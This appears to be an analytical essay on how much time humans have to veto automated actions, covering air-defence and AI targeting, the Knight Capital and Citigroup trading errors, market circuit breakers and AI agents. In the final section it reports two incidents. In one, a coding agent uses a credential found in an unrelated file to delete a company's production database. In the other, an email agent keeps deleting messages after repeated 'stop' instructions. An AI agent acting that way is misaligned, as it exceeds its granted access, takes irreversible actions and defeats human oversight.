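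Official findings on a more recent case are even more limited. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) reports that Kuwaiti air defences mistakenly shot down three F-15Es on the night of 1 March, US time, during an attack by Iranian aircraft, ballistic missiles and drones. All six crew members ejected safely.

The announcement did not identify the weapon. New Lines Magazine's *A ‘Friendly Fire’ Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026) said a Patriot battery was generally suspected, but noted that The Wall Street Journal's anonymous sources blamed a Kuwaiti fighter jet. A pilot firing on another aircraft would face a different decision from a Patriot crew supervising an automatic launch. Because neither the cause nor the timeline has been established, we can't draw a conclusion about human vetoes from this incident.

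The same caution applies to an American F-16 that crashed near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December 2026. Toropin (2026) reports in *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* that the military attributed the crash to "incorrect targeting" by another US aircraft and was still investigating. The pilot ejected and was in good condition.

### AI-assisted targeting

In air defence, the speed of the approaching object limits the time for review. In planned strikes, the number of proposed targets can limit it, because software can produce names or locations faster than people can examine them. A reviewer with an eight-hour shift has almost five minutes for each of 100 proposals, but only 29 seconds for each of 1,000. Commanders can allow more time for each proposal by adding reviewers or accepting fewer strikes.

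The journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine in 2024 that, according to Israeli intelligence officers, a program called Lavender had marked tens of thousands of people in Gaza as suspected militants. One officer reported spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly checking that the target was male. The officers said the army knew the program was wrong about 10 per cent of the time. If so, an officer approving 50 targets a day would approve about five people whom the program had wrongly marked, because checking their sex would catch very few of the errors.

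The Israeli military disputed this account. It described Lavender as a database for comparing intelligence sources and said analysts had to examine each target independently. The officers were anonymous, and outsiders could not check how long typical reviews took.

Experiments suggest that a quick review may not catch a computer's bad advice. Cummings cites one in which volunteers watched gauges while doing a tracking task, with an automated aid that sometimes gave wrong directions. Of the 40 volunteers, 39 followed at least some of the wrong directions, although they could have checked the gauges and seen the errors. In a later experiment by some of the same researchers, people who had to justify their performance made fewer such errors. The tasks were simple simulations, so the effect may be larger or smaller in a military headquarters. But having to explain an approval helps only if the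 reviewer has time to look for a reason to refuse, and for most planned strikes a commander can allow more than 20 seconds.

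## Making a stop take effect at a trading firm

A trading firm's computers can send more than a thousand orders a second, so nobody can check orders one at a time as a Patriot crew checks targets. People watch the totals and step in when something looks wrong. By then the harm has usually begun, and it keeps growing until the computers stop, even if somebody decided to stop them much earlier. The American firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million on 1 August 2012 because its staff needed about 45 minutes to stop a faulty program.

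### The eighth server

Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), traces the failure to SMARS, a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. SMARS contained an old function, Power Peg, that Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. Power Peg had used a counter to determine when a customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not test whether Power Peg still worked without it.

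On 27 July 2012, Knight began installing new code on SMARS's eight servers for a New York Stock Exchange programme due to start on 1 August. The code was meant to replace Power Peg and reused the setting that had once switched it on. A technician forgot to copy the new code to the eighth server, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a second person to check. As a result, the same setting started the new code on seven servers and Power Peg on the eighth.

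The first sign came at 8.01 a.m. on 1 August, when an internal system began emailing a group of staff about a "Power Peg disabled" error. It sent 97 of these emails before the market opened at 9.30. Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived.

At 9.30 the eighth server began processing the first of 212 customer orders. Without its counter, it kept sending new orders to the exchanges long after the customers had their shares. Senior staff saw large positions building up in an account for trades that Knight's systems couldn't match to a customer. But the account also held positions from other sources, so they couldn't quickly tell where the new ones were coming from.

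The technology team looked for the fault while the system kept trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Power Peg was still on those servers, so more customer orders activated it and the problem got worse.

By the time the orders stopped, Knight had made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. It had bought about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. The SEC counted completed trades, though some summaries, including WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*, give the figure as 4 million orders.

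### What each minute cost

A loss of $460 million over 45 minutes averages about $10 million a minute, or $170,000 a second, though the losses probably mounted faster after the failed repair. *Knight Capital's software snag causes big 3Q loss* (Wagner, 2012) reports that Knight put the direct loss at $461.1 million and took a further $143 million charge, not included in this average, for its weaker brand and competitive position.

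The SEC gives no clock times between the opening of the market and the end of the faulty orders, but press interviews supply some of the missing detail. *Why did flawed trade software not trigger a shutdown* (Silver-Greenberg, Popper and de la Merced) reports that some Knight employees and exchange officials noticed the erratic orders within minutes and sent alarmed messages to Knight's managers. The table uses both accounts to divide the delay among the six stages of a veto.

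| Stage | What happened at Knight | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Emails from 8.01, then large positions on a monitoring screen | By about 9.30 |
| Alert | Staff and the exchange contacted managers | Within minutes of 9.30 |
| Understanding | Technicians searched for the fault | Unknown, probably most of the 45 minutes |
| Decision | Staff had no guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system | Unknown |
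| Action and stopping | At least one repair failed before the orders stopped | Over by about 10.15 |

If the managers had the messages by 9.35, the later stages took 40 minutes and cost roughly $400 million at the average rate. If the clock starts with the first email, Knight had 89 minutes of available time to prevent the whole loss, but its required time was about 134 minutes.

Knight's technicians were trying to find out what was wrong with SMARS, but to disconnect it they only needed to know that it was sending wrong orders. They had probably worked that out before they attempted the repair, since the repair involved removing code from SMARS's servers. The SEC concluded that Knight should have given its technology staff clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market.

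### Limits that act before an order leaves

Knight was already subject to the SEC's market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, which was intended to prevent this kind of loss. The SEC adopted the rule in November 2010, and most of it applied to brokers from July 2011. In *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), the SEC gave the example of a faulty program that sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If the firm takes two minutes to detect the problem, the program will have sent 120,000 orders worth $720 million.

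The rule's text, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), requires brokers to have controls that reject three kinds of order before they reach the market:

- orders that would take a customer or the broker over a preset credit or capital limit
- orders outside sensible limits on price or size, whether singly or over a short period
- orders that look like duplicates

A preset limit needs no human reaction time because people make the judgement in advance. They might spend a week deciding how much the firm can afford to risk, and the computer then checks each order against that figure before sending it. A faster program does more damage while a person decides whether to stop it, but with a preset limit the damage depends mainly on the limit. In the SEC's example, a $30 million limit would block further orders after five seconds. If the program ran ten times faster,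 the limit would take effect after half a second, still at $30 million.

Knight had set a limit of $2 million on the account where the unwanted positions built up, but had not connected it to anything that could block orders. The positions grew by about $2.5 million a second on average, so a working limit would probably have stopped the orders within about a second. A limit that low might have blocked legitimate trades on other days, because the account had several uses.

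Knight relied mainly on people watching a screen that showed positions after trades were made. The screen had no automatic alarms and didn't display the limits, so viewers had to know them already. It also fell behind when trading was heavy. Yet Knight knew how to build an automatic stop, because one of its trading groups had strategies that shut down when their losses passed a limit.

Knight agreed to pay $12 million in the first case the SEC brought under the rule, according to the SEC's announcement (2013). Firms still have trouble setting limits well. *Market Access Rule*, a summary of inspection findings by FINRA, which oversees American brokers, describes firms that set unreasonable thresholds or exempted some types of order from the checks. It also warns firms to make sure temporary limit increases end on time.

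### Alerts and kill functions in the EU

European rules require both preset limits and human supervision. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires algorithmic trading firms to block orders with unusual prices, values or volumes, and to limit how many messages they send to an exchange. Firms must also count how often a trading strategy repeats. After a set number of repetitions, the system must switch itself off and stay off until a designated staff member turns it back on.

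That last control would probably have stopped Knight's eighth server early on. It refuses orders by default when the time expires, so the investigator can take an hour without adding to the loss. A mistaken refusal also does much less harm than it would in missile defence, because a firm can usually resend a blocked order later. The regulation allows this in exceptional cases if the risk-management staff verify the order and a designated person authorises it.

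For problems that get past the limits, the regulation requires real-time alerts within five seconds of the event. The sister regulation for trading venues (on EUR-Lex) gives the reason, which is that alerts should be as close to instantaneous as technology allows. At its average rate of loss, Knight would have lost about $850,000 in five seconds.

The five-second deadline covers only producing the alert. Staff must then respond "in a timely manner", but the regulation sets no specific time limit for noticing the alert, understanding it or deciding what to do. Even if every alert arrived on time, staff could still spend most of an hour working out what one meant.

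To shorten the last two stages, the regulation requires firms to have a "kill functionality" that can immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders. A firm must be able to identify the algorithm and the trader, desk or client behind each order, which Knight's staff struggled to do. Under the regulation's first chapter, *General Organisational Requirements*, compliance staff must have access to the kill function or be in constant contact with someone who does. Firms must also test their emergency contact procedures, including those for outside trading hours.

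The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) reports in its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) that most firms have built in controls that act before a trade, but that their practices often differ and are not always robust. ESMA advises firms to consider retesting an algorithm whenever they change the logic of its kill switch. According to the briefing, the rules still apply when a trader approves each order, because the algorithm has chosen some of the order's details.

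### The 711 warnings at Citigroup

A trader's approval did not protect Citigroup's London trading business from a mistaken order on 2 May 2022. The trader wanted to sell $58 million of European shares to offset part of the risk from a client's trade. At 8.54 a.m. the trader typed 58 million into the box for the number of units of a share index instead of the box for their value. The index stood at about $7,684, so the order came to $444 billion.

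Two UK regulators investigated. According to the Financial Conduct Authority's (FCA) *Final Notice* (2024), the trader checked the size of the order in a field that normally showed its value. Because a price feed was down, the system had substituted a price of minus one. The field therefore showed minus 58 million, which looked right for a sale of $58 million.

At 8.56 a window opened with 711 warnings, but only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. Most were for soft blocks, which a trader can override, and the rest were for hard blocks, which a trader cannot. The trader overrode all the soft blocks at once without reading the whole list. A second window showed the correct total for the remaining orders, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

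The trader had no deadline, because this was management by consent. But reading 711 warnings at one a second would have taken almost 12 minutes, while overriding them took a click. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), in its own *Final Notice* (2024), criticised the bank for warnings that traders could easily click through. Even a careful reader might have missed the size of the mistake. The warning about the order's total value was at the bottom of the list and showed only a message that the system couldn't find the value because market data was missing.

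Once the orders reached the trading algorithm, 284 alerts appeared on a monitoring screen within six seconds. The team that normally watched the screen was on leave, and the desk covering for them did not pass the alerts on. While the orders traded, that desk was phoning colleagues and reading news services to find out why the market had fallen. A second monitoring team used software that filtered out all but eight of the alerts. That team raised the problem by email at 9.31, about 20 minutes after the trader cancelled the orders.

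Citigroup sold $1.4 billion of shares by mistake and lost $48 million. The trading lasted nearly 14 minutes. Nobody at the bank recognised the mistake for about the first ten, until the trader noticed it at 9.07 on a screen that showed the bank's overall risk. The trader then needed another three and a half minutes to find the order and, after several attempts, cancel it.

The loss could have been far larger. Hard blocks had removed $248 billion of the orders, and automatic controls later suspended another $163 billion. The algorithm also spread its sales over the day, so when the trader cancelled, the bank had sold less than 1 per cent of the $189 billion that reached the algorithm.

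According to the FCA, a hard block on the total value of an order would have prevented the incident. Citigroup's New York desk had used one since 2013, and by 2022 its limit was $4 billion. The London desk got the same limit 11 days after the mistake. The bank also tightened a control that suspended trading in a stock when its price moved too far. It had loosened the price threshold from 5 to 15 per cent during the market turmoil of March 2020 and had not reviewed it since.

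The EU has since moved towards hard blocks as well. The law firm CMS reports in *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* that ESMA's briefing treats hard blocks as mandatory and soft blocks as strongly recommended, although the briefing is not legally binding. It followed a review prompted by a sudden fall in Nordic share prices in 2022.

### What a kill switch leaves behind

A kill switch can cancel waiting orders, but it can't reverse trades. When Knight's orders stopped, the firm still had about $6.65 billion of unwanted positions, split almost evenly between shares it had bought and shares it had sold. If the whole market had risen or fallen, gains on one side would have offset most of the losses on the other. But if the shares it had bought had fallen 1 per cent while those it had sold had risen 1 per cent, Knight would have lost another $66 million.

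Halting all orders can also stop trades that reduce risk. The Citigroup trader expected the client's trade to leave the bank with about $1.1 billion of exposure to share prices until the desk offset it. If a kill switch had blocked all its orders that morning, the bank could have lost about $11 million from a 1 per cent fall in the market.

A firm can limit this cost by stopping only the faulty program. At Knight, that would have meant disconnecting SMARS, which handled at least 1 per cent of US share trading, while the rest of the firm kept working. However, somebody has to identify the right program first. The European Commission likewise says in the introduction to its regulation that a firm can withdraw orders effectively only if it always knows which algorithm, trader or client is responsible for them.

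Whether to stop at once or keep checking depends on how likely the fault is to be real. Suppose a needless halt costs $5 million, a real fault costs $10 million a minute, and one more minute of checking would show whether the fault was real. Waiting is cheaper only if the chance of a real fault is below one in three. Knight's staff were looking at positions far beyond a $2 million limit, so they had good reason to stop immediately, but their screen didn't show the limit.

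A firm can do this calculation before anyone is under pressure and tell staff when to press the switch. The EU regulation requires firms to have a policy on using the kill function, and plans for the orders and positions that remain after a shutdown. Firms must test these arrangements every year and train staff in them. They must also be able to shut an algorithm down without disrupting the market.

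## Automatic trading pauses that give people time

A firm can shut down its own faulty algorithm, but it can't stop a fall in prices that thousands of firms' programs are causing together. Exchanges therefore use circuit breakers, rules that automatically pause trading when prices move too far or too fast. The pause doesn't wait for a person to act, much as a level 3 car stops by itself when the driver doesn't respond. People can then notice the problem, understand it and decide what to do while trading is stopped.

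An automatic pause stops trading without waiting for people to react. The drawback is that anyone who urgently needs to sell has to wait. Unlike a stopped car, a paused market normally restarts when the time runs out, whether or not anyone has worked out what went wrong.

### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large American companies, fell almost 9 per cent below its opening level, then recovered most of the loss within about 15 minutes. The SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American futures markets, published a joint account that September. It centres on the E-Mini, a futures contract that follows the S&P 500 index of large companies and was then worth about $55,000.

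| Time (p.m.) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2.32 | A mutual fund company starts a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth $4.1 billion |
| 2.41 to 2.44 | High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and resell very quickly, sell about 2,000 contracts they have built up, and the E-Mini falls 3 per cent |
| 2.45.13 to 2.45.27 | These traders buy and sell 27,000 contracts but end up with only about 200 more, and the price falls another 1.7 per cent |
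| 2.45.28 | The exchange pauses E-Mini trading for five seconds |
| 2.45.33 | Trading resumes, and prices steady and then rise |
| 2.45 to 3.00 | Many individual shares trade at absurd prices |
| About 3.00 | Most shares are back near their earlier prices |

SIFMA (2020), a trade association for American securities firms, puts the E-Mini's fall at about 5 per cent in under five minutes.

The fund's program was set to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. When high-frequency traders passed the same contracts back and forth, volume rose, so the program sold faster. The regulators thought this selling set off the crash.

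Nanex, a market data firm, disagreed. *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes* (Golub, Keane and Poon, 2012) summarises its argument that the program waited for buyers to accept its offers and made most of its sales after the price had hit bottom. The regulators' figures partly support this, since the program had sold only about 35,000 of its 75,000 contracts by 2.45. High-frequency traders probably didn't start the crash either. *The Flash Crash*, a study of detailed trading records by Kirilenko and colleagues, found that they traded as they had on the three previous days. Their usual trading still made the fall worse once heavy selling had begun.

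### What five seconds could do

The exchange, CME, had a safeguard against chains of stop-loss orders, which are instructions to sell automatically once a price falls to a chosen level. Each sale can push the price low enough to trigger the next. According to IFM (2011), the safeguard paused trading for five seconds, during which traders could still enter, change or cancel orders.

A program that reacts in milliseconds had time to revise its orders hundreds of times during the five-second pause. Just before the pause, about 4,000 contracts were changing hands every second, and the waiting buy orders had shrunk to about $58 million, or 1,100 contracts, enough for less than a third of a second at that pace. Sellers were using up new buy orders almost as soon as they arrived, but during the pause those orders could accumulate. The pause probably did little to slow the fund's own program, because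 five seconds is only a twelfth of the minute over which it measured volume.

In five seconds, a trader who was already watching the E-Mini could have cancelled an order or sent one prepared earlier, but could not have found out why prices were falling or whether they had fallen too far. In the driving experiments, viewers needed about seven seconds just to count the cars around them.

Human judgement probably mattered more in the minutes after the pause. Many firms' trading programs had shut off automatically when prices moved sharply, and staff had to check whether the price data were right and how much risk they could take before switching them back on. Kirilenko and colleagues found that "fundamental buyers", who buy to hold a position, eventually stepped in and pushed prices up. The five-second pause may have helped them by stopping the fall long enough for a decision to be worth making.

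CME Group (2010) said the pause let traders supply orders that led to the recovery, and the regulators also concluded that a pause can give people time to reassess and programs time to reset. CME had an interest in crediting the pause. The timing fits this explanation, but a safeguard that acts only after an extreme fall will often seem to cause a rebound that would have happened anyway, and we can't know what prices would have done that afternoon without the pause.

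### Price bands and market-wide halts

The United States already had market-wide circuit breakers in 2010, but they halted trading only if the Dow fell by at least 10 per cent, and after 2.30 p.m. a 10 per cent fall no longer triggered a halt. In June the SEC approved breakers for individual shares. According to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010), exchanges had to stop trading in a share for five minutes if its price moved 10 per cent within five minutes. The pause began only after someone had traded at the bad price, so a single mistaken trade could trigger it.

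Its replacement, Limit Up-Limit Down, refuses the bad trade first. The SEC approved it as a pilot in 2012 and permanently in 2019. The LULD Plan Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) describes how it works between 9.30 a.m. and 4 p.m.:

1. Computers average a share's price over the previous five minutes and set a band around it. The band is 5 per cent either way for most large companies' shares and 10 per cent for most others, with wider bands for shares priced at $3 or less.
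2. No trade may take place outside the band. For a large company's share averaging $25, the limits are $23.75 and $26.25.
3. If the lowest price that any seller will accept drops to $23.75, a "limit state" begins. The same happens if the highest price that any buyer offers reaches $26.25.
4. If other traders take up those orders within 15 seconds, or the traders who placed them cancel, normal trading continues. Otherwise the share enters a five-minute pause.

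For most large companies' shares, the bands double in width for the last 25 minutes of the day, when trading is heavy.

The 15 seconds mainly filter out brief limit states. In 2025 there were 97,195 limit states but only 10,763 pauses, about one for every nine. Programs probably resolved most of the limit states that didn't lead to a pause. If every limit state had led to one, traders would have faced nearly 390 pauses on an average day instead of 43, and might well have stopped paying attention to them.

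A five-minute pause is long enough to look for news, withdraw an order or telephone a colleague, but it may be too short to find the cause of a problem. Citigroup's London desk needed about ten minutes to notice its own mistaken order, and Knight's staff needed 45 minutes to stop a faulty program. Even if people don't find the cause in time, the band limits how far the price can move before the next pause.

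Market-wide halts depend on how far the S&P 500 has fallen since the previous day's close.

| Fall in the S&P 500 | Before 3.25 p.m. | From 3.25 p.m. |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 15-minute halt | No halt |
| 13% | 15-minute halt | No halt |
| 20% | Trading ends for the day | Trading ends for the day |

The 7 and 13 per cent halts can each happen only once a day, so after a 7 per cent halt, trading stops again only if the index's loss nearly doubles, to 13 per cent.

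The SEC has allowed Nasdaq to extend trading to 23 hours a day, five days a week, as reported in FindKnowDo's *SEC Approves Nasdaq Rule Change to Extend Trading to 23 Hours*. New price bands for 9 p.m. to 4 a.m. are due to start on 6 December 2026. For most shares, the SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) sets the lower limit at 20 per cent below the official close or the last sale by 7.45 p.m., whichever is lower, and the upper limit at 20 per cent above whichever is higher. A share that closed at $50 and last sold for $55 by 7.45 p.m. could therefore trade overnight between $40 and $66.

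When a share reaches its overnight limit, trading pauses only if the exchange that lists it calls a halt, which it may do if orders keep arriving outside the band. The halt lasts until the overnight session ends, so one called at 10 p.m. would last six hours. The SEC reasons that few people trade at night, so a share should reopen when more buyers and sellers are likely to be present. Until the exchange acts, a share can stay stuck at its limit, and its owner may find nobody willing to buy at the lowest permitted price.

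### When related markets stay open

The five-second pause in May 2010 applied to futures, while shares kept trading. Buyers for many shares disappeared as the E-Mini was recovering. Between 2.40 and 3 p.m., more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60 per cent above or below their earlier values. More than two minutes after the futures market reopened, shares in the consulting firm Accenture sold for one cent, down from about $40 earlier that afternoon. The exchanges later cancelled these trades.

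A pause on one exchange can also push orders to others. Golub and colleagues explain that the New York Stock Exchange could slow trading in a single share for up to a minute or two while a specialist looked for more orders. Other exchanges kept trading the same share, sometimes with few buyers. Some people blamed the crash on this difference, though Nanex rejected that explanation.

Price bands covering every exchange were meant to prevent this, and they were severely tested on 24 August 2015. Share prices had fallen sharply in China, and American futures hit their own limit and stopped trading for the five minutes before the stock market opened. Many shares on the New York Stock Exchange then opened late. The SEC's staff counted 1,278 pauses in 471 shares and funds that day, about 30 times the daily average for 2025.

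Most of the pauses were in exchange-traded funds, which hold a basket of shares and trade like a share themselves. Traders normally keep a fund's price close to the value of its basket by buying whichever is cheaper and selling the other. That morning they often couldn't tell what the basket was worth, because some of its shares had not opened or were themselves paused. One large fund that tracks the S&P 500 fell 26 per cent at its worst, although the index never fell more than 5.3 per cent. Some funds reopened at a poor price, hit their limits and paused again. The extra time was of little use to people who lacked the prices they needed to judge what a fund was worth.

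The index figure was misleading because it included old prices for shares that had not yet opened. Another large fund tracking the same index fell 7.8 per cent, past the 7 per cent threshold for a market-wide halt, but the halt did not trigger because it depends on the index.

After that morning, exchanges changed how they restart trading in a paused share. The share reopens through an auction, in which the exchange collects orders and trades as many as it can at one price. Under rules that took effect in 2017, if that price would fall outside set limits, the exchange extends the pause by five minutes and widens the limits. Other exchanges must wait for the listing exchange to reopen the share. Trading therefore stays paused by default if the price still looks wrong, which suits a market where information may be missing when the first five minutes run out.

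### Whether traders rush to beat a halt

Traders who expect a trading halt may sell early because they won't be able to sell during it, and if enough of them do, their selling triggers the halt. Economists call this the magnet effect.

In January 2016 China introduced a rule that halted trading for 15 minutes when its main index of large companies fell 5 per cent, and closed the market for the day at 7 per cent. The index reached both limits on the first day. Three days later it fell 5 per cent within 15 minutes of opening, then reached 7 per cent about two minutes after trading resumed. Regulators suspended the rule that night. Prices were already falling for other reasons, including worries about the economy, so the rule may not have caused all the selling. But because the limits were only two percentage points apart, investors had good reason to sell as soon as the halt ended.

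Something similar happened in the United States in October 1997, when an older rule halted trading after the Dow fell 350 points. Trading resumed half an hour later, and the index fell another 200 points in about 25 minutes, which closed the market for the day.

The current American limits are much further apart. The S&P 500 reached the first limit four times in March 2020, as the COVID-19 pandemic spread.

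| Date | Halt began | Fall at the close |
|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9.34 a.m. | 7.6% |
| 12 March | 9.35 a.m. | 9.5% |
| 16 March | 9.30 a.m. | 12.0% |
| 18 March | 12.56 p.m. | 5.2% |

On three of the four days, the index closed lower than when the halt began. A lower close doesn't in itself mean the halt failed, since a pause gives people time to find a price and the right price may be lower. The index also never reached the 13 per cent limit, though it probably would have if investors had rushed to sell as they did in China.

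An industry working group concluded in 2021 that the halts had calmed the market without doing harm, and the SEC made the market-wide rules permanent the following year. The group included exchanges that run the halts, and it had only four cases to study. Three of them provide little evidence about whether people rush to trade before a halt, because the market opened close to the limit. On 16 March the halt came one second after the opening, so nobody had time to react to the approaching limit during normal trading. The index approached the limit in the middle of the day only on 18 March. The American evidence that trading stays calm as the limit approaches is therefore thin, though the evidence that it restarts in an orderly way is somewhat better.

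### Price swings faster than human reaction

Some price swings end before anyone could notice them. *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time* (Johnson, Zhao and colleagues, 2013) argues that markets behave differently at such speeds. An earlier version of the study, *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* (2012), counted 18,520 swings in American share prices between 2006 and 2011, about 12 per trading day. In each swing, the price moved at least ten times in the same direction, by more than 0.8 per cent in total, in less than 1.5 seconds.

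A chess grandmaster takes about 0.65 seconds just to realise that her king is in checkmate. Johnson and colleagues found that the pattern of price swings changes at about the same timescale. The sizes of swings lasting more than a second followed a power law, in which each doubling of size makes a swing rarer by a constant factor. The sizes stopped following this law when they included swings shorter than about 0.65 seconds for falls and 0.95 seconds for rises. They interpret this change as the point where people lose their influence and programs set prices alone.

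Their explanation is crowding. In their model, N traders or programs watch the last m price movements and choose among 2^(m+1) different strategies. The important quantity is the number of strategies per trader:

η = 2^(m+1) / N

If η is above 1, few traders share a strategy, and their trades tend to cancel out. Very fast programs have to be simple and use little past information, so m is small and η falls below 1. With m = 3 and 160 programs, there are only 16 strategies, so ten programs share each one on average and tend to buy or sell together. Price fluctuations then grow in proportion to the number of traders, N, so four times as many traders would produce fluctuations four times as large. With η well above 1, fluctuations grow roughly with the square root of N, so they would only about double.

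The match with the grandmaster's reaction time is suggestive, but the price data did not show who was trading. Johnson and colleagues acknowledged that other explanations were possible and that data identifying the traders might be needed to choose between them.

Golub and colleagues blame the market's rules instead. They examined 5,140 price swings from four volatile months and traced 68 per cent of them to intermarket sweep orders. These let a trader buy or sell immediately on one exchange, even at poor prices, as long as they also send orders to match the best price displayed on every other exchange. The rules protect only those best prices, so a large order can keep trading at worse prices on one exchange while better ones are still available elsewhere. On 7 October 2008, 58 trades, all but the first of them sweep orders, pushed Goldman Sachs shares down 1.6 per cent in less than 0.4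 seconds, and the price recovered immediately.

Johnson and colleagues had doubted that a rule caused the swings, partly because rises and falls were about equally common. That is evidence against a rule that restricts only selling, but a sweep order can push a price either way. The objection of Golub and colleagues is therefore strong for the events they traced. However, they left more than a quarter of the swings unclassified, and the type of order doesn't show whether a person or a program decided to send it.

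Later work also suggests that machines alone do not cause these swings. Braun, Fiegen and colleagues (2017), in *Impact and Recovery Process of Mini Flash Crashes*, attribute at least 60 per cent of the swings they studied to single large orders to trade at whatever price was available. Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr (2025), in *Ultrafast Extreme Events*, found 526 swings in 100 heavily traded shares in 2014 and 1,461 in 2021. The gap between buyers' and sellers' prices tended to widen beforehand, which suggests that too few orders were waiting in the market. Any trader can cause such a shortage by cancelling orders, and a person can set off a swing by placing a large order. But the two studies come from the same research group, and Henrichs and colleagues did not have the full record of waiting orders needed to test their explanation directly.

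Nobody can veto a swing in progress, whatever its cause. The 15-second limit state is far too slow, since the swings in Golub's sample lasted 0.4 seconds on average. The price band can stop a swing in time because the exchange applies it to each trade. In March 2012, shares in the exchange company BATS fell from $15.25 to a small fraction of a cent within 1.5 seconds of their first trade. A 10 per cent band around the opening price would have blocked every trade below about $13.70. BATS withdrew the shares from trading later that day.

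Most very fast swings stay within the bands. The average swing in Golub's sample was 2.45 per cent, well below the 5 per cent limit for large companies, so neither the band nor the pause would stop a typical one. Narrower bands would stop more of them, but would also interrupt trading whenever real news moved a price by 2 or 3 per cent.

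## Stopping an AI agent that is already acting

An AI agent takes far fewer actions per second than a trading program, but a single action can wipe out a company's data. An exchange can block bad trades by checking whether each price is within an allowed range. Agents, by contrast, run commands, edit files and send emails, and no single number separates the harmful actions from the useful ones. People who use agents therefore often rely on being able to stop them partway through a task.

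### Where a stop can land

An agent is a language model with an ordinary computer program around it. The two work in a cycle:

1. The program gives the model text to read, such as a user's request.
2. The model reasons about the request by generating more text.
3. The model calls a tool, for instance by writing a command that deletes a file, and the program runs the command.
4. The program adds the result to the text, the model reads it, and the cycle starts again.

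An agent is easiest to stop between steps, when the program running it can refuse to run the next command. Typing "stop" to the agent is less direct, because the message has no effect until the program adds it to the text the model reads, and even then the model may continue.

A stop that arrives while the agent is reasoning can prevent its next action, because nothing outside the agent has changed yet. But if the message has to wait for the reasoning to finish, the delay may be minutes. Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2026) report in *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?* that OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS took more than six minutes on average for each problem in a set of programming tests. They could not run their experiments on closed models because the companies' interfaces did not let them add information while a model was reasoning. That has begun to change. A September version of the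 agent program OpenClaw lets users correct GPT-6 Astra before it finishes its response, on connections that support it, according to OpenClaw's *Release notes* (2026).

Once an agent has sent a command to another computer, stopping the agent does not stop the command. A Patriot crew can still abort a missile after launch, but many computer systems carry out a command immediately and provide no way to cancel it.

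### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for reservations and customer records. On 24 April 2026 a coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's production database, which held its customers' live data. The founder's account is in Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

The agent was doing a routine task in a test environment when a credential didn't match. It searched for another, found one in an unrelated file, and used it to send the cloud provider, Railway, a single request to delete a storage volume. Crane had created that credential to manage web domains and did not know it could also delete data. The request also deleted the backups, which Railway kept on the same volume.

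The deletion took nine seconds, according to Crane, whose figure Tom's Hardware repeats in *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* (2026). It isn't clear when the nine seconds began. Abdelwahab, writing on behalf of Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says that its system ran such requests immediately and could not undo them, so for much of the nine seconds it may have been too late to stop the deletion.

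If the hypothetical supervisor with a median veto time of eight seconds had been watching and had all nine seconds, she would have stopped the deletion 58 per cent of the time. Even that estimate is optimistic, because she would have needed to know that the volume held live data and that the credential could delete it, and Crane did not know what the credential could do.

An attentive watcher might have stepped in earlier, when the agent began searching unrelated files for a credential, which was arguably the first sign of trouble. But an agent can open a file and use what it finds within seconds, and searching files is a normal part of a coding agent's work.

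Crane reached Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, which is quick for a person but about 67 times as long as the deletion took. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, and its customers spent a Saturday reconstructing bookings from payment records and emails. Railway later recovered all the data and now delays such deletions for 48 hours.

### Four messages to OpenClaw

In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of AI alignment at Meta, had several minutes to stop an AI agent, but her messages had no effect. She was using OpenClaw, an open-source agent that ran on a Mac mini and took instructions by chat. She had asked it to go through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, but to do nothing until she told it to. The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* reports that this had worked for weeks on a test inbox.

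Yue's real inbox was much larger. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so when a conversation grows too long, the program replaces the older parts with a summary, which is called compaction. According to Yue, compaction lost her instruction to wait for her consent. Nothing else made the agent wait, so it began clearing out the inbox.

Willison (2026) reproduces Yue's post and describes the attached screenshot. At 6.00 p.m. Yue asked the agent what it was doing, then wrote "Do not do that" at 6.01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6.02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6.03. The agent kept running commands, including one with a note to keep looping until everything old was gone. Yue ran to the Mac mini and killed all the processes on it. By then the agent had moved hundreds of emails to the trash or the archive. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records the case from press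 reports.

The two cases failed at different stages of the veto.

| Stage | PocketOS | OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | No warning before the deletion | The agent's commands appeared in the chat |
| Alert | Railway's system asked for no confirmation | Yue was reading the chat by 6.00 |
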